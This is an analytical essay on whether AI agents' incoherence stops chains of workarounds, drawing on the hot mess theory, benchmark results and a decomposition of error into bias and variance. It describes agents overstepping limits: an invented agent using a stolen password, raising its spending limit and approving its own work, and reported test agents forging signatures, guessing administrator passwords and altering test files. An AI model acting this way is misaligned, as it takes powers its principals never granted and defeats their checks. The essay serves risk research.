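# Does incoherence stop AI agents from chaining workarounds into something dangerous?

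## The worry about chained workarounds and the argument that they break down

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or sending a message. Software carries out the action, the model sees the result, and it chooses again until the task is complete or something stops it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines agents more loosely as AI systems "that accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world", and its examples include research reports, online purchases and software development. A run is one agent's whole sequence of reasoning and actions on one task.

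Agents on long tasks sometimes use a workaround, which is a way past an obstacle that the people or organisation they work for did not approve. Several workarounds form a chain when each makes the next possible. The worry is that chains in runs nobody is watching closely could end in serious harm. The reply is that agents lose their way as runs get longer, so the chains break before they cause serious harm.

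### An invented example

One evening, a manager asks an agent to email the quarterly sales report to the directors by nine the next morning, then goes home. The agent doesn't have permission to open the folder with the northern region's figures. While looking for another copy, it finds a colleague's password in an old setup file and uses it to log in and read the figures.

The report also needs a market data set that costs £600, but ordinary staff may spend only £200. The agent opens the purchasing page from the colleague's account and finds that anyone can raise the limit by registering as a "project owner" on a form meant for project managers. It registers and buys the data. Company rules also require approval from the finance director, who is on a plane, before the report goes out, but a project owner may name a stand-in approver. The agent names the colleague, approves the report from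 the colleague's account and sends it at 8:40 a.m.

The password let the agent into the purchasing page, the purchasing page made it a project owner, and being a project owner gave it an approver. If the agent had stopped at the locked folder, it could not have taken either of the later steps. The manager got the report on time and nothing terrible happened. But the company now has an agent that can log in as somebody else, spend three times the staff limit and approve its own work, and nobody chose to give it any of these powers.

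Real agents have done similar things in tests. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models (models that anyone can download) in simulated organisations, on 97 office scenarios where an agent could not both finish the job and keep a rule. The approvers were away, and no tool let the agent send anyone a request. In one scenario, a research grant payment needed two signatures and had only one. Google's Gemma 4 12B tried to sign in the name of an authorised signatory, but the payment tool refused. The model then stopped and reported that the payment was waiting. The software running the agent prompted it to continue. After the second prompt, the model noted that the exception procedure was for re-sending payments that a bank had returned, but used it to make the payment anyway. In another run, a larger Gemma model needed a code owner's approval for a software change.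 It used an emergency option to make a reviewer who had already approved the change an interim code owner, which is very close to the stand-in approver in the invented case.

Averaged over the models, agents broke a rule written in an internal document in 32.2% of runs, and in 43.6% when standing instructions and automatic prompts pressed them to finish. Under that pressure, the rate ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% depending on the model. The two cases above involve only one or two workarounds each, so they are good evidence that agents take such steps but much weaker evidence about long chains.

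The pattern also appears outside simulated paperwork. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer-use tasks, found it in the stronger models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. When stuck, these agents tended to go out of bounds to force the task through, including by trying to raise their own privileges, where a careful human assistant would have paused or asked.

### Why the chain needs no master plan

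The agent didn't need an overall plan to steal a password, gain spending power and take over approvals. When it used the password, it was trying to get some sales figures and had no use yet for the power to approve anything. Each step was a way around the obstacle it faced at the time. The steps show a direction only in hindsight, so someone reading the log on Friday might see a plot.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested coding agents on tasks with a barrier that legitimate repairs could not remove. Every detected unsafe request came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. The requests included guessing administrator passwords, trying to read protected credentials, and altering a test file so that the tests ran a substitute for the locked code. Gemini 3.5 Flash made such requests in 18.0% of these runs, and the three models with the next-highest rates did so in about 3 to 4%. When the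 agents also had a tool for handing the task off, only 29 runs still contained an unsafe request. That result is hard to reconcile with a hidden scheme, since a scheming agent would have little reason to abandon its plan when given a way to report that it was stuck. The reasons agents wrote down in *Unfinished-Bench* also suggest that they were not following a hidden scheme. In a sample of violations under pressure to finish, 83% cited the user's goal.

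A local habit is enough to produce steps like these, and training can create one. If models are rewarded for finishing tasks, training will tend to strengthen whatever helps them finish, including trying another login or looking where they aren't supposed to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an account of a break-in by the company's own agents, describes agents that rarely gave up on seemingly impossible tasks and training that had reinforced out-of-bounds probing. The account also describes some agents that came to pursue access, information and credentials as generally useful.

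Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider the same issue for a future AI with human-level or greater abilities. The objection is that such an AI might have no single final goal and might instead act on many competing rules of thumb, each triggered by context, so it might never seek power. They answer that training selects rules of thumb for their usefulness, and that gaining power is useful, so the selected rules may well include dangerous ones. They also expect such a system to be able to plan, but they grant that systems without one coherent goal may be less drawn to the extreme forms of power-seeking. Their argument concerns a hypothetical and very powerful AI, whereas the office case requires only that an agent habitually picks up access when access would help, which is much less than they argue for.

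A commenter on Turner's *Intrinsic power-seeking* mentions small habits of this type, such as keeping some savings or buying a little spare computing power to be safe, even when the agent could not say what it would use them for. Like insurance, these reserves are usually unnecessary but occasionally useful. Turner suggests that trained agents may seek power in ways that aren't part of a larger plan.

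Such habits could add up because some gains help with nearly every task. For example, a password that an agent obtains for one spreadsheet also opens the purchasing page. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this idea in 2012, under the name instrumental convergence. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things, such as power and resources, because they raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals.

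Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that agents won't necessarily pursue power just because it would help with many goals. Money would help Thorstad, who still would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. And an agent that pursues some power may not pursue enough to cause a catastrophe. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the instrumental convergence thesis but expects it to predict behaviour better where agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. A purchasing page does not offer that chance.

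Most of this is compatible with the worry about chained workarounds. That worry rests on the modest claim that access helps with many tasks and on the observation, from experiments like the ones above, that agents sometimes take access they should not have, but neither shows how far a chain will continue.

### The derailment argument

A chain that no plan holds together looks fragile. Somewhere in the small hours the agent might start reformatting tables and never stop, or lose track of the password as its notes pile up, or decide that the task was really to redesign the sales database. Call any such loss of course a derailment, whether the run halts, loops, wanders or takes up a different aim. The derailment argument holds that this happens soon enough, and often enough, to protect us:

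1. Serious harm needs a long chain of workarounds.
2. The longer a run lasts, the likelier it is to go off course.
3. Going off course ends the chain or scatters it.
4. This stays true of more capable models.
5. Attempts are too few for rare completed chains to matter.

Therefore chains of workarounds are not a serious danger.

No single author states the argument in this form. It draws mainly on the hot mess view, which holds that capable AI systems will fail mostly through inconsistent behaviour and seldom through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The people who developed that view write about AI failures in general. Applying it to chains of workarounds is an inference from their work, so it would be wrong to attribute all five premises to them.

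The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein set out the view in a 2023 essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. Sohl-Dickstein observed that common stories of AI catastrophe assume a very intelligent machine will be so coherent that it takes over the world as a step towards one fixed goal. Humans are intelligent but don't behave like that. From this and a small survey of researchers' judgements, the essay concluded that "superhuman pursuit of a misaligned goal is not a likely outcome" of building such machines. But the essay also noted, importantly for premise 4, that what an agent can achieve is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability grows faster than that fraction shrinks, the agent becomes more effective even as it becomes less coherent.

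Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, later ran experiments, reported in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They measured how consistent models' errors are across repeated attempts at the same task, and found that the errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned and acted. They add that random variation typically builds up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it, and that actions in the world are often irreversible. This is the closest the paper comes to premise 2. From their results, they predict that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry, and lets the plant melt down.

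The power plant example is less reassuring than the derailment argument requires, because drifting off course is what causes the disaster. Hägele and colleagues predict what kind of failure to expect, but they don't claim that incoherent failures are harmless. They also make an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake, and they want more attention to reward hacking, where a model collects its reward by unintended means. If agents learn workarounds because training rewarded them, the habit may fall under that exception.

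A sharp reply to the paper, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argued that the paper's technical sense of "incoherence" does not support conclusions about future misalignment. In the comments, members of the paper's team agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications, and said that they had studied only consistency between separate attempts. One of them still expected a model's pursuit of a goal it was not trained for to be "less likely to be coherent across time and space". None of them came much closer than this to claiming that a chain of workarounds would break down.

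Each premise can fail on its own, and the damage to the argument depends on which one does. If serious harm does not need a long chain of workarounds, an agent's tendency to go off course after several hours would not prevent it. The password in the old set-up file, for example, might have belonged to somebody who can delete the payroll records, and the agent could then delete them with one workaround and one careless command. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives a reason to think many of the worst outcomes are harder to cause than that. It describes acquiring power and undermining human control as difficult things that only quite capable AIs could do. But the argument requires these outcomes to take a long chain of steps, and a difficult task does not necessarily take many steps.

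If long runs turn out to be no more likely to go off course than short ones, perhaps because agents check their work and recover from mistakes, then the number of steps required won't help prevent a dangerous chain of workarounds. Any remaining protection has to come from passwords, limits, approvals and people looking at logs.

Agents might also derail constantly without ending the chain. The agent in the example could forget the report but keep its power to approve things, and use that power for whatever task replaced the report. Or it could stop partway and leave the colleague's password in a notes file, where the next agent to work on the report would find it and continue from where the first one stopped.

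If more capable models turn out to be more coherent, the argument would hold only for weaker ones. Redwood Research expects people to use more capable AIs more heavily, with wider access and less checking, so the protection that incoherence provides would shrink as the possible damage grew.

The number of attempts also matters, because a chain can be completed even when the other four premises are all true. If one run in a million ended in serious harm, ten million runs would produce about ten such cases. Premises 1 to 4 can show at most that completion is rare in any one run. Whether that is rare enough depends on the number of runs and on how bad a single completed chain would be.

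## What "incoherent" can mean

Suppose the manager in the office example reads the log the next morning and complains that the agent behaved incoherently all night. The complaint could mean at least five different things:

- The agent had no single describable goal. It wanted sales figures, then a data set, then an approval, and no one aim accounts for all of it.
- Its parts worked against each other. For instance, it kept copying the northern figures into a shared folder while a clean-up script that it had started kept deleting them.
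- Its errors were inconsistent across repeated attempts. If the manager ran the same job ten times from the same starting point, the report would go wrong in ten different ways.
- It lost direction within one run. It began the evening on the sales report, and by 2 a.m. it was redesigning the sales database.
- It simply made many errors, such as opening the wrong files, misreading dates and needing four tries to log in.

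The derailment argument is about losing direction within one run. Much of the evidence that people might offer for it is about something else.

Writers on AI risk have often linked "coherence" to the pursuit of a single goal. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes a line of thought that connects coherence with "goal-directed" AI, which consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Hägele and colleagues instead used "incoherence" for the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts. When readers disputed that usage, a member of the team, commenting on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, named two other kinds of coherence that the team had not studied in its paper: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single transcript resemble each other.

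The derailment argument depends on within-run persistence, which is how steadily an agent pursues the same outcome during one run. Resemblance within a transcript is close to this but different, because an agent could misread every date in the same way all night while its aim changed every hour.

### The 2023 survey

Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay proposed that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. Neither "intelligent" nor "coherent" has an accepted, measurable definition, so Sohl-Dickstein asked 14 scientists, all personal acquaintances, for their judgement. All had or were working towards a PhD, and all had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both.

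Four subjects wrote lists of well-known machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. The lists had 60 entities in total, including an oak tree, an ant, the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the US Congress. Five subjects then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. One of the intelligence judges had also written the list of organisms. Hägele and colleagues count 15 subjects when they restate the survey, probably because they counted this person twice.

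The intelligence judges were to consider only each entity's capability and ignore, as far as possible, how effectively the entity used it. The coherence judges received one question in three wordings: how well they could explain an entity's behaviour as an attempt to optimise a single fixed utility function (a rule that scores every outcome by how much the entity wants it), how well the behaviour fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

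Sohl-Dickstein took sensible precautions. The subjects did not know the hypothesis, and each began with the entities in a random order. No subject judged both qualities, so none could let a theory about how the two are related influence their ranking.

Sohl-Dickstein averaged the rankings and found the predicted pattern among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models. In each group, the entities that one set of judges considered more intelligent tended to be those the other set considered less coherent. One reader who summarised the plots called the correlation strong for creatures and models, and moderate for organisations.

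When all the groups were plotted together, the pattern held within each kind of entity, but the kinds were separated from each other. At the same estimated intelligence, the judges considered machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures. The models also received low intelligence ratings. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* noticed that only two of the five intelligence judges put GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, above an oak tree.

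Comparisons between different kinds of entity are especially unreliable. At least one judge ranked every organisation above every individual human because organisations consist of humans and the judge saw no other obvious way to compare them.

Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot, with results that were "suggestive rather than definitive", and listed several ways it could mislead. The group was small and its members had similar backgrounds. The pattern might break down if sufficiently intelligent entities examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent. People may also mistake actions they don't understand for incoherent ones. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because it does more things that we can't follow.

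The most serious problem is that the judges' rankings for coherence differed widely, though their rankings for intelligence were fairly similar. Sohl-Dickstein suspected that they had understood the coherence question in different ways. The error bars were still smaller than the effect, so chance disagreement probably does not explain the pattern. But if six people answered different questions, it is hard to know what their average answer measures.

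For organisations there may also be a selection effect, as another commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* pointed out. People only think of listing notable institutions, and both intelligence and coherence help an institution become notable. If the list therefore tends to leave out institutions that lack both, the rest can show a negative correlation between intelligence and coherence even if the two are unrelated in institutions generally. The commenter did not think this explained the result for animals and plants.

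### Why a thermostat beats Google

A diagram in Sohl-Dickstein's essay has a thermostat in the corner for machines that are extremely coherent and not at all intelligent. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* used the thermostat to show that the three wordings mix different notions. The wordings about a utility function and a set of goals suggest something with one specific, well-defined goal. By that standard, a thermostat is more coherent than Google. The "hot mess" wording describes something whose parts push the world in different directions. Someone with a job, three children and an allotment has goals that are hard to sum up in a sentence, but those goals don't necessarily undermine one another.

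A thermostat also looks like it has a goal only in the setting that people built for it. If someone leaves a window open in January, the thermostat will keep the heating on all winter. A person who did the same would look careless or confused, but the thermostat doesn't, because it has no way to shut the window.

One commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* described a similar case, an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree won't pull the lever when it is dry, and a rat probably would, but the tree seems more coherent because a much simpler description covers everything it does. If the survey's judges were ranking how easy each entity is to describe, the survey found that cleverer things are harder to describe. That is unsurprising, and it is almost no evidence about whether an agent will stick to one job overnight.

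The essay's suggestions for better measures also cover several notions of incoherence. For machine learning models, Sohl-Dickstein suggested testing how much performance changes with small changes to the task or to the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). This is close to measuring whether errors are consistent across attempts. For organisations, he suggested estimating how much money, time or staff goes to activities that don't directly serve the mission. This is closer to measuring whether the parts work together, although a company can waste half its budget without any conflict between its departments. Both measurements would be useful, but the same score for a company and a language model would not mean they were incoherent in the same way.

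### Some hard cases

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a rock counts as extremely coherent under the definition that Hägele and colleagues use. A member of their team replied that the measure is undefined for a rock until someone specifies what the rock was trained to do and how to score it. That is correct, but a rock is still very coherent in the everyday senses. "Stays where it is" describes its behaviour completely, it never departs from that behaviour, and none of its parts work against each other. It is also harmless on its own, so coherence without any ability is not dangerous.

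A broken model that always gives the same answer is a better test, because it at least has a task. Suppose it answers "B" to every question in a multiple-choice exam with four options. If the correct answers are spread evenly, it gets three-quarters of the questions wrong, and the same ones every time it takes the exam. A member of the paper's team agreed that the measure counts such a model as extremely coherent. But the model isn't pursuing anything, so errors can be consistent without coming from a steady aim.

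Inconsistent behaviour can also be a deliberate strategy. Goalkeepers soon learn to anticipate a footballer who always shoots penalties to the left, so a good penalty taker mixes left and right unpredictably. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* raised this problem for games in general, where the best strategy is often to randomise. An observer who treats "left" as the correct answer will judge the player very inconsistent, even though the player is trying to score every time and may look excellent to someone counting goals.

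For agents, it therefore matters whether we compare the steps or the results. Two runs of the office job might reach the same purchasing page by different steps, one using a password from an old file and the other asking a colleague for a login. Hägele and colleagues mostly avoid this difficulty because they score final answers and the results of software tests.

Some people join a gym every January, stop going by the middle of February, and join again the next January. Another commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* gives this kind of cycle as a clear human case of parts that fail to work together, where the parts are the same person at different times. The person loses direction, but in the same way every year, so someone who has seen the cycle a few times can predict the next lapse. Low persistence and consistent failure can therefore go together, as they would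 in an agent that forgot its task after three hours on every attempt.

A large company can be disorganised and still be powerful. One participant in the same discussion thought that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though far more capable. They distinguished "relative coherence", meaning how well something organises its parts compared with how well it could, from "absolute coherence", meaning its ability to put many things together at all. A big company may do badly on relative coherence and extremely well on absolute coherence. Its legal department can pursue one lawsuit for six years while marketing and sales fight over the logo, and that fight does little to protect the people being sued.

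### Strong agents that are a mess

The writer gwern made the most forceful version of this objection in the comments on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. Gwern read the essay as depending on the assumption that a stronger agent can harm a weaker one only if the stronger agent is also more coherent. Combined with the survey's finding that stronger agents are less coherent, this assumption implies that they cannot harm weaker ones, so humans have nothing to fear from a superintelligent AI. Gwern thought the assumption was so obviously false that arguing about the survey was pointless.

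To show this, gwern rewrote the opening of the essay in the voice of an amoeba reassuring other amoebas that humans are too inconsistent to threaten them. But humans kill amoebas all the time, on purpose or by accident, when they clean the bathroom or pour bleach down a drain. The amoebas may be more coherent than the humans, but that doesn't protect them. Gwern added that the US Congress came near the bottom of the survey for coherence, yet Sohl-Dickstein still has to obey its laws.

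In the same discussion, Lauro Langosco suggested that it would be more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its environment. Humans are a mess, but we build helicopters and roads, which would hardly appear by accident. On this view, a system is dangerous if it is good enough at achieving outcomes that we can't choose, even if it has many complicated objectives. A commenter on *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* sarcastically imagined somebody taking comfort in "an extremely powerful machine that has various conflicting goals".

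Sohl-Dickstein's essay compares the risks from incoherence to industrial accidents and misinformation, and does not claim that incoherent AI would be harmless. So gwern attacked a much stronger assumption than Sohl-Dickstein needed. A more modest claim would be that incoherence makes a powerful agent less dangerous than its power alone would suggest.

Gwern also considered that claim, and asked how much less dangerous incoherence makes an agent, how quickly incoherence would have to grow to cancel the growth in power, and whether estimates of an agent's power already account for its incoherence. Nobody in the discussion had numbers, and the survey can't provide them because the judges who rated intelligence were told to ignore how effectively each entity used it.

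Another commenter multiplied intelligence by coherence, as the essay does, and called the result "general competence". The commenter proposed repeating the usual arguments about AI risk with competence in place of intelligence. Treating coherence as one factor in what an agent can do seems right. The commenter also thought that training and the market would both favour competent systems, so developers trying to build useful AI would get coherence along with intelligence. That is plausible for coherence on the tasks developers pay for, but it's unclear how far that coherence extends to anything else.

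Gwern's amoeba example shows that incoherent agents can be harmful, but it doesn't refute the derailment argument. Killing amoebas with bleach takes one step, and someone who loses interest halfway through pouring has still poured half the bottle. The derailment argument is about harm that takes many steps, where each step depends on the last and the agent has no overwhelming advantage over the passwords and spending limits in its way. A lapse of attention could matter a great deal there.

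It does suggest looking at persistence, though. The bleach came from a chemical industry, which took a very large number of steps to build. Humans managed it despite being inconsistent in almost every way the survey's judges could have had in mind, because enough people stayed with particular projects for long enough.

### Why the argument needs low persistence

Incoherence breaks a chain only if the agent stops working toward the next step during the run in which it is building the chain. The derailment argument therefore depends on low within-run persistence, which the other kinds of incoherence don't guarantee.

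An agent with no single describable goal can still complete a chain of workarounds, as the agent in the office example did. Similarly, people without a life plan can still pay off a mortgage. A capable agent with one fixed goal would tend to keep pursuing it, but an agent without one may also stay on course, partly because its surroundings help. In the office example, the manager's request is still in the agent's instructions at 3 a.m., and the password is still in the file.

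Conflict between an agent's parts will stop a chain of workarounds if the conflict is about the chain. If the agent keeps undoing the steps it has just taken, the chain will get nowhere. But most conflicts need not be like that. An agent might switch all night between writing a short report and a thorough one, without any part of it objecting to the use of a borrowed login as a workaround.

Inconsistent errors across attempts are the easiest to confuse with low persistence. Ten runs of the same job could each settle on a different wrong aim in the first minute and pursue it until morning. One might collect passwords, another delete old files, and a third buy data that nobody wants. The errors would be inconsistent across runs, yet every run would be persistent. If all ten runs instead abandoned the job at 3 a.m. to reformat the same tables, their errors would be consistent, but none would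 have stayed on course.

The example of the distracted power plant AI can cause this confusion because the AI loses direction within one run, whereas Hägele and colleagues compare separate attempts in their experiments.

One reason to expect the two to go together comes from a commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, who considered an agent that picks an objective at random and then pursues it. If the agent loses track of what it was doing yesterday, it is liable to pick a different objective today and end up flailing. This is a good point about agents that lose track, but an agent that can read a record of its earlier steps has much less need to choose again, so an objective it first picked at random can stay fixed. Whether this happens reliably in long runs is an empirical question that comparing the final results of separate runs cannot answer.

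An agent can make many errors and still be persistent. If it fails to log in three times and succeeds on the fourth, it still gets access. Some mistakes do end a chain of workarounds, for example by locking the account or alerting the colleague whose password it is, and an agent that makes more mistakes will make more of these. But if it can notice an ordinary mistake and try again, it may get further than a careful agent that stops at the first refusal.

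## Measuring whether longer reasoning makes errors less consistent

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., January 2026) provides the main experimental support for the hot mess view. Its finding about longer attempts has held up fairly well against criticism, but it is much weaker evidence for premise 2, which is about a single run going off course.

### Splitting an error in two

Statisticians often divide error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around their average. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilos too much has bias but no variance. A scale that is right on average but shows a different weight each time has variance but no bias. If the correct answers contain no noise of their own, the parts add up:

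error = bias² + variance

In textbooks, the scatter usually comes from training a model again and again. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each finished model fixed and repeated the question. A language model picks its words partly at random, so its answers can differ. They defined error-incoherence as the share of the error that is variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

The share of error that comes from variance is 0 when every attempt makes the same error, and 1 when the answers vary but are correct on average. For a set of questions, this share is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors.

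Take a question with four options, where A is correct. A model answers A in 40% of attempts, B in 30%, C in 20% and D in 10%. Write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. The correct answer is then (1, 0, 0, 0), and the model's average answer is (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The squared distance between them is the squared bias:

bias² = (1 − 0.4)² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.50

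By the same method, the squared distance from the average is 0.50 for an answer of A, 0.70 for B, 0.90 for C and 1.10 for D. Weighting these by how often the model gives each answer yields the variance:

variance = 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 1.10 = 0.70

A wrong answer always has a squared distance of 2 from the correct one, and the model is wrong 60% of the time, so the error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.20. This matches the sum 0.50 + 0.70. Error-incoherence is 0.70 / 1.20, or about 0.58.

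Other ways of answering the same question give these results:

| How the model answers (A is correct) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 40%, B 30%, C 20%, D 10% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.58 |
| Always B | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Guesses evenly among all four | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Never A; B, C and D equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| A 99%, B 1% | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

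Blind guessing scores 0.50, lower than the first model, even though the first model favours the right answer. A model that is right 99% of the time scores 0.99. So a high score means that whatever errors a model makes mostly don't repeat, not that the model behaves chaotically.

For most of their multiple-choice charts, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the formula based on logarithms of probabilities, and they asked the strongest models to give a probability for each option instead of a single letter. Squared error gave qualitatively similar results.

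### A tiny error that is almost all variance

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* bases an objection on the last row of the table. A hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence above 0.999, but its error is minute. The objection is that this high error-incoherence gives no reason to conclude that the model won't coherently pursue goals contrary to our interests.

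A member of the paper's team replied that this would be a much better position, since any goal the model had not been trained to pursue would vary between copies and over time. The variation between copies follows from the measure, because if errors differ between attempts, a thousand copies of the model are unlikely to make the same mistake together. But the measure doesn't show that goals would vary over time, since it compares separate attempts and doesn't track changes within one. The situation is reassuring mainly because the error is so small.

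Another objection in the critique is that the paper rules out, by assumption, AI systems that hide a goal and wait to act on it. The team member answered that such a system's behavior would count as bias, because it would reliably cause an outcome nobody intended. That is true if the system acts on its goal during the test, but a system that behaves well whenever somebody is measuring it adds nothing to the measured bias or variance.

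### What the models had to do

Two of the tests were multiple-choice exams, GPQA on graduate-level science and MMLU on general knowledge. Hägele and colleagues asked each question preceded by one of ten sets of worked examples and took three answers per set, for 30 attempts per question. They also ran one model 100 times per question and found that the estimates stabilized at around 30 attempts. This holds for averages over the whole exam but not necessarily for a single question, where a rare answer may first appear on the fiftieth attempt.

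A third test, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 real software problems for an agent to fix. The agent worked through a bare command line, with a limit of 250 messages and one hour. Each model attempted each problem 30 times. The team scored every unit test (a small automatic check of the code) separately, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If an agent's code passes a given test in 80% of runs, that test contributes 0.04 of squared bias and 0.16 of variance.

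The last set of questions concerned safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training goals. The team again took 30 answers per question. An open-ended version had no correct answers to measure bias against, so they converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured only how much the answers varied. In the one multiple-choice example they print, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected. They chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the data, so it isn't typical.

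The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. Hägele and colleagues did the research in summer 2025, and these models are now well behind the best ones.

### Does longer reasoning cause the scatter?

The team sorted questions by how much the models wrote before answering, or by how many actions the agents took, and divided them into equal groups. Error-incoherence rose with length on the exams, the software problems and the safety questions. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same level of error-incoherence, and it rose at nearly the same rate, although the bigger models answered more questions correctly. On the software problems, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose fastest, while o4-mini's started higher and rose more slowly.

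Difficulty may confound the comparison, because models write more on hard questions and also get more of them wrong. Making more mistakes does not by itself raise the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose a model wavers between the right answer and one tempting wrong answer, and chooses the wrong one with probability q. Then the squared bias is 2q² and the variance is 2q(1 − q), so error-incoherence is 1 − q. As the question gets harder, q rises and error-incoherence falls, because more of the model's answers are the same wrong one. A rise in error-incoherence with difficulty is therefore a real finding about these models, though it could still be an effect of difficulty rather than length.

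To deal with this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at that question's median length, so both halves covered the same questions. Accuracy was similar, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. The same happened on the software problems when they split the runs by number of actions. This is much better evidence than the sorted groups, and it rules out the simple version of the difficulty objection.

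A correlation between longer reasoning and more scattered errors doesn't show that length causes the scatter. Some wrong answers need a long argument before they look plausible. If the correct answer to a physics problem is A, forgetting a factor of two might lead straight to B, while C and D appear only after a page of algebra. Short attempts would end at A or B, and long attempts could end anywhere. The extra scatter would come from the question, and any reasoner who got it wrong would show the same pattern. The causation could also run the other way, with uncertainty about the answer leading a model to write more.

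A direct test would make a model think for longer and check whether its errors become less consistent. The team did something close to this by raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model write more before it answers. On GPQA, larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself were the problem, larger budgets should have increased error-incoherence. But the team also cites a 2025 study by Ghosal and colleagues, who found more variance when they forced models to continue by inserting the word "Wait" into their reasoning. That is a crude way to prolong reasoning, and I would not expect the result to resemble ordinary reasoning very closely.

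Reasoning length also means different things for different models. *HyperLogic* (2026), a Chinese logical reasoning benchmark, tested seven recent models on the same puzzles. The median reasoning length was about 15,000 tokens (word fragments) for Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro and about 53,000 for GLM-5.3. The models tended to check their work repeatedly, sometimes writing out a complete answer several times. Among puzzles of similar difficulty, the link between length and correctness varied from model to model. The benchmark tested accuracy, not consistency, but its results give reason to doubt that long reasoning always indicates the same thing.

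### Averaging many attempts

Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help because they give a model more room to backtrack and correct itself. They looked for signs of this by counting how often the Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" while reasoning. The explanation is plausible, but the counts don't support it. On GPQA they found no clear relation between the counts and error-incoherence, and on MMLU more frequent use of "Wait" went with higher error-incoherence.

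Averaging has a much clearer effect. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question, combined them into ensembles of up to 32 answers, and compared ten ensembles of the same size. Variance fell in inverse proportion to ensemble size and bias did not change, as the mathematics requires. In the four-option example above, an ensemble of 32 would cut the variance from 0.70 to about 0.02, and error-incoherence from 0.58 to about 0.04. The squared bias would still be 0.50, so the averaged answer would be wrong in nearly the same way every time.

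An agent usually can't take an action 32 times, such as sending an email, and average the results. But it could compare 32 plans before carrying one out, which might remove much of the scatter from its actions.

### Bigger models

Within the Qwen3 family, bigger models made fewer errors on MMLU questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, although the team calls the latter trend noisy. On the hardest questions, bigger Gemma 3 models also made less consistent errors, but bigger Llama 3 models did not. Reasoning length predicted error consistency better than model size did.

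The result on easy questions may partly reflect mistakes in the exam's answer key. The calculation assumes the key has none, so when the key is wrong and a good model gives the right answer every time, the formula counts this as a perfectly consistent error.

The team also ran a small artificial test. They used an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function, to generate 20,000 paths on a four-dimensional function. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict each next step as a string of digits. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. After training, each network generated 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Bias fell much faster than variance as the networks got larger. The team concludes that the networks learn the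 right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

The networks in this test always chose the most likely digit, so repeated attempts from one starting point gave the same result. The variance is the spread of end points across different starting points, which makes the result hard to compare with the exams. But the test follows individual runs over time, and it comes closer to measuring derailment than anything else in the paper. Small networks reached a point after which they could no longer follow the correct path and stopped making progress, while larger networks followed it for longer. So the share of variance rose with size while the networks got better at staying on course, which is almost the opposite of what one would expect from the derailment argument.

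*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the smallest networks are biased because they can't follow the path, not because they are inclined to go somewhere else. A member of the "Hot Mess" team replied that a lack of ability can cause an observed inclination. That may be true by definition, but it doesn't show that a network unable to do the calculations is a useful model of an AI with the wrong goal.

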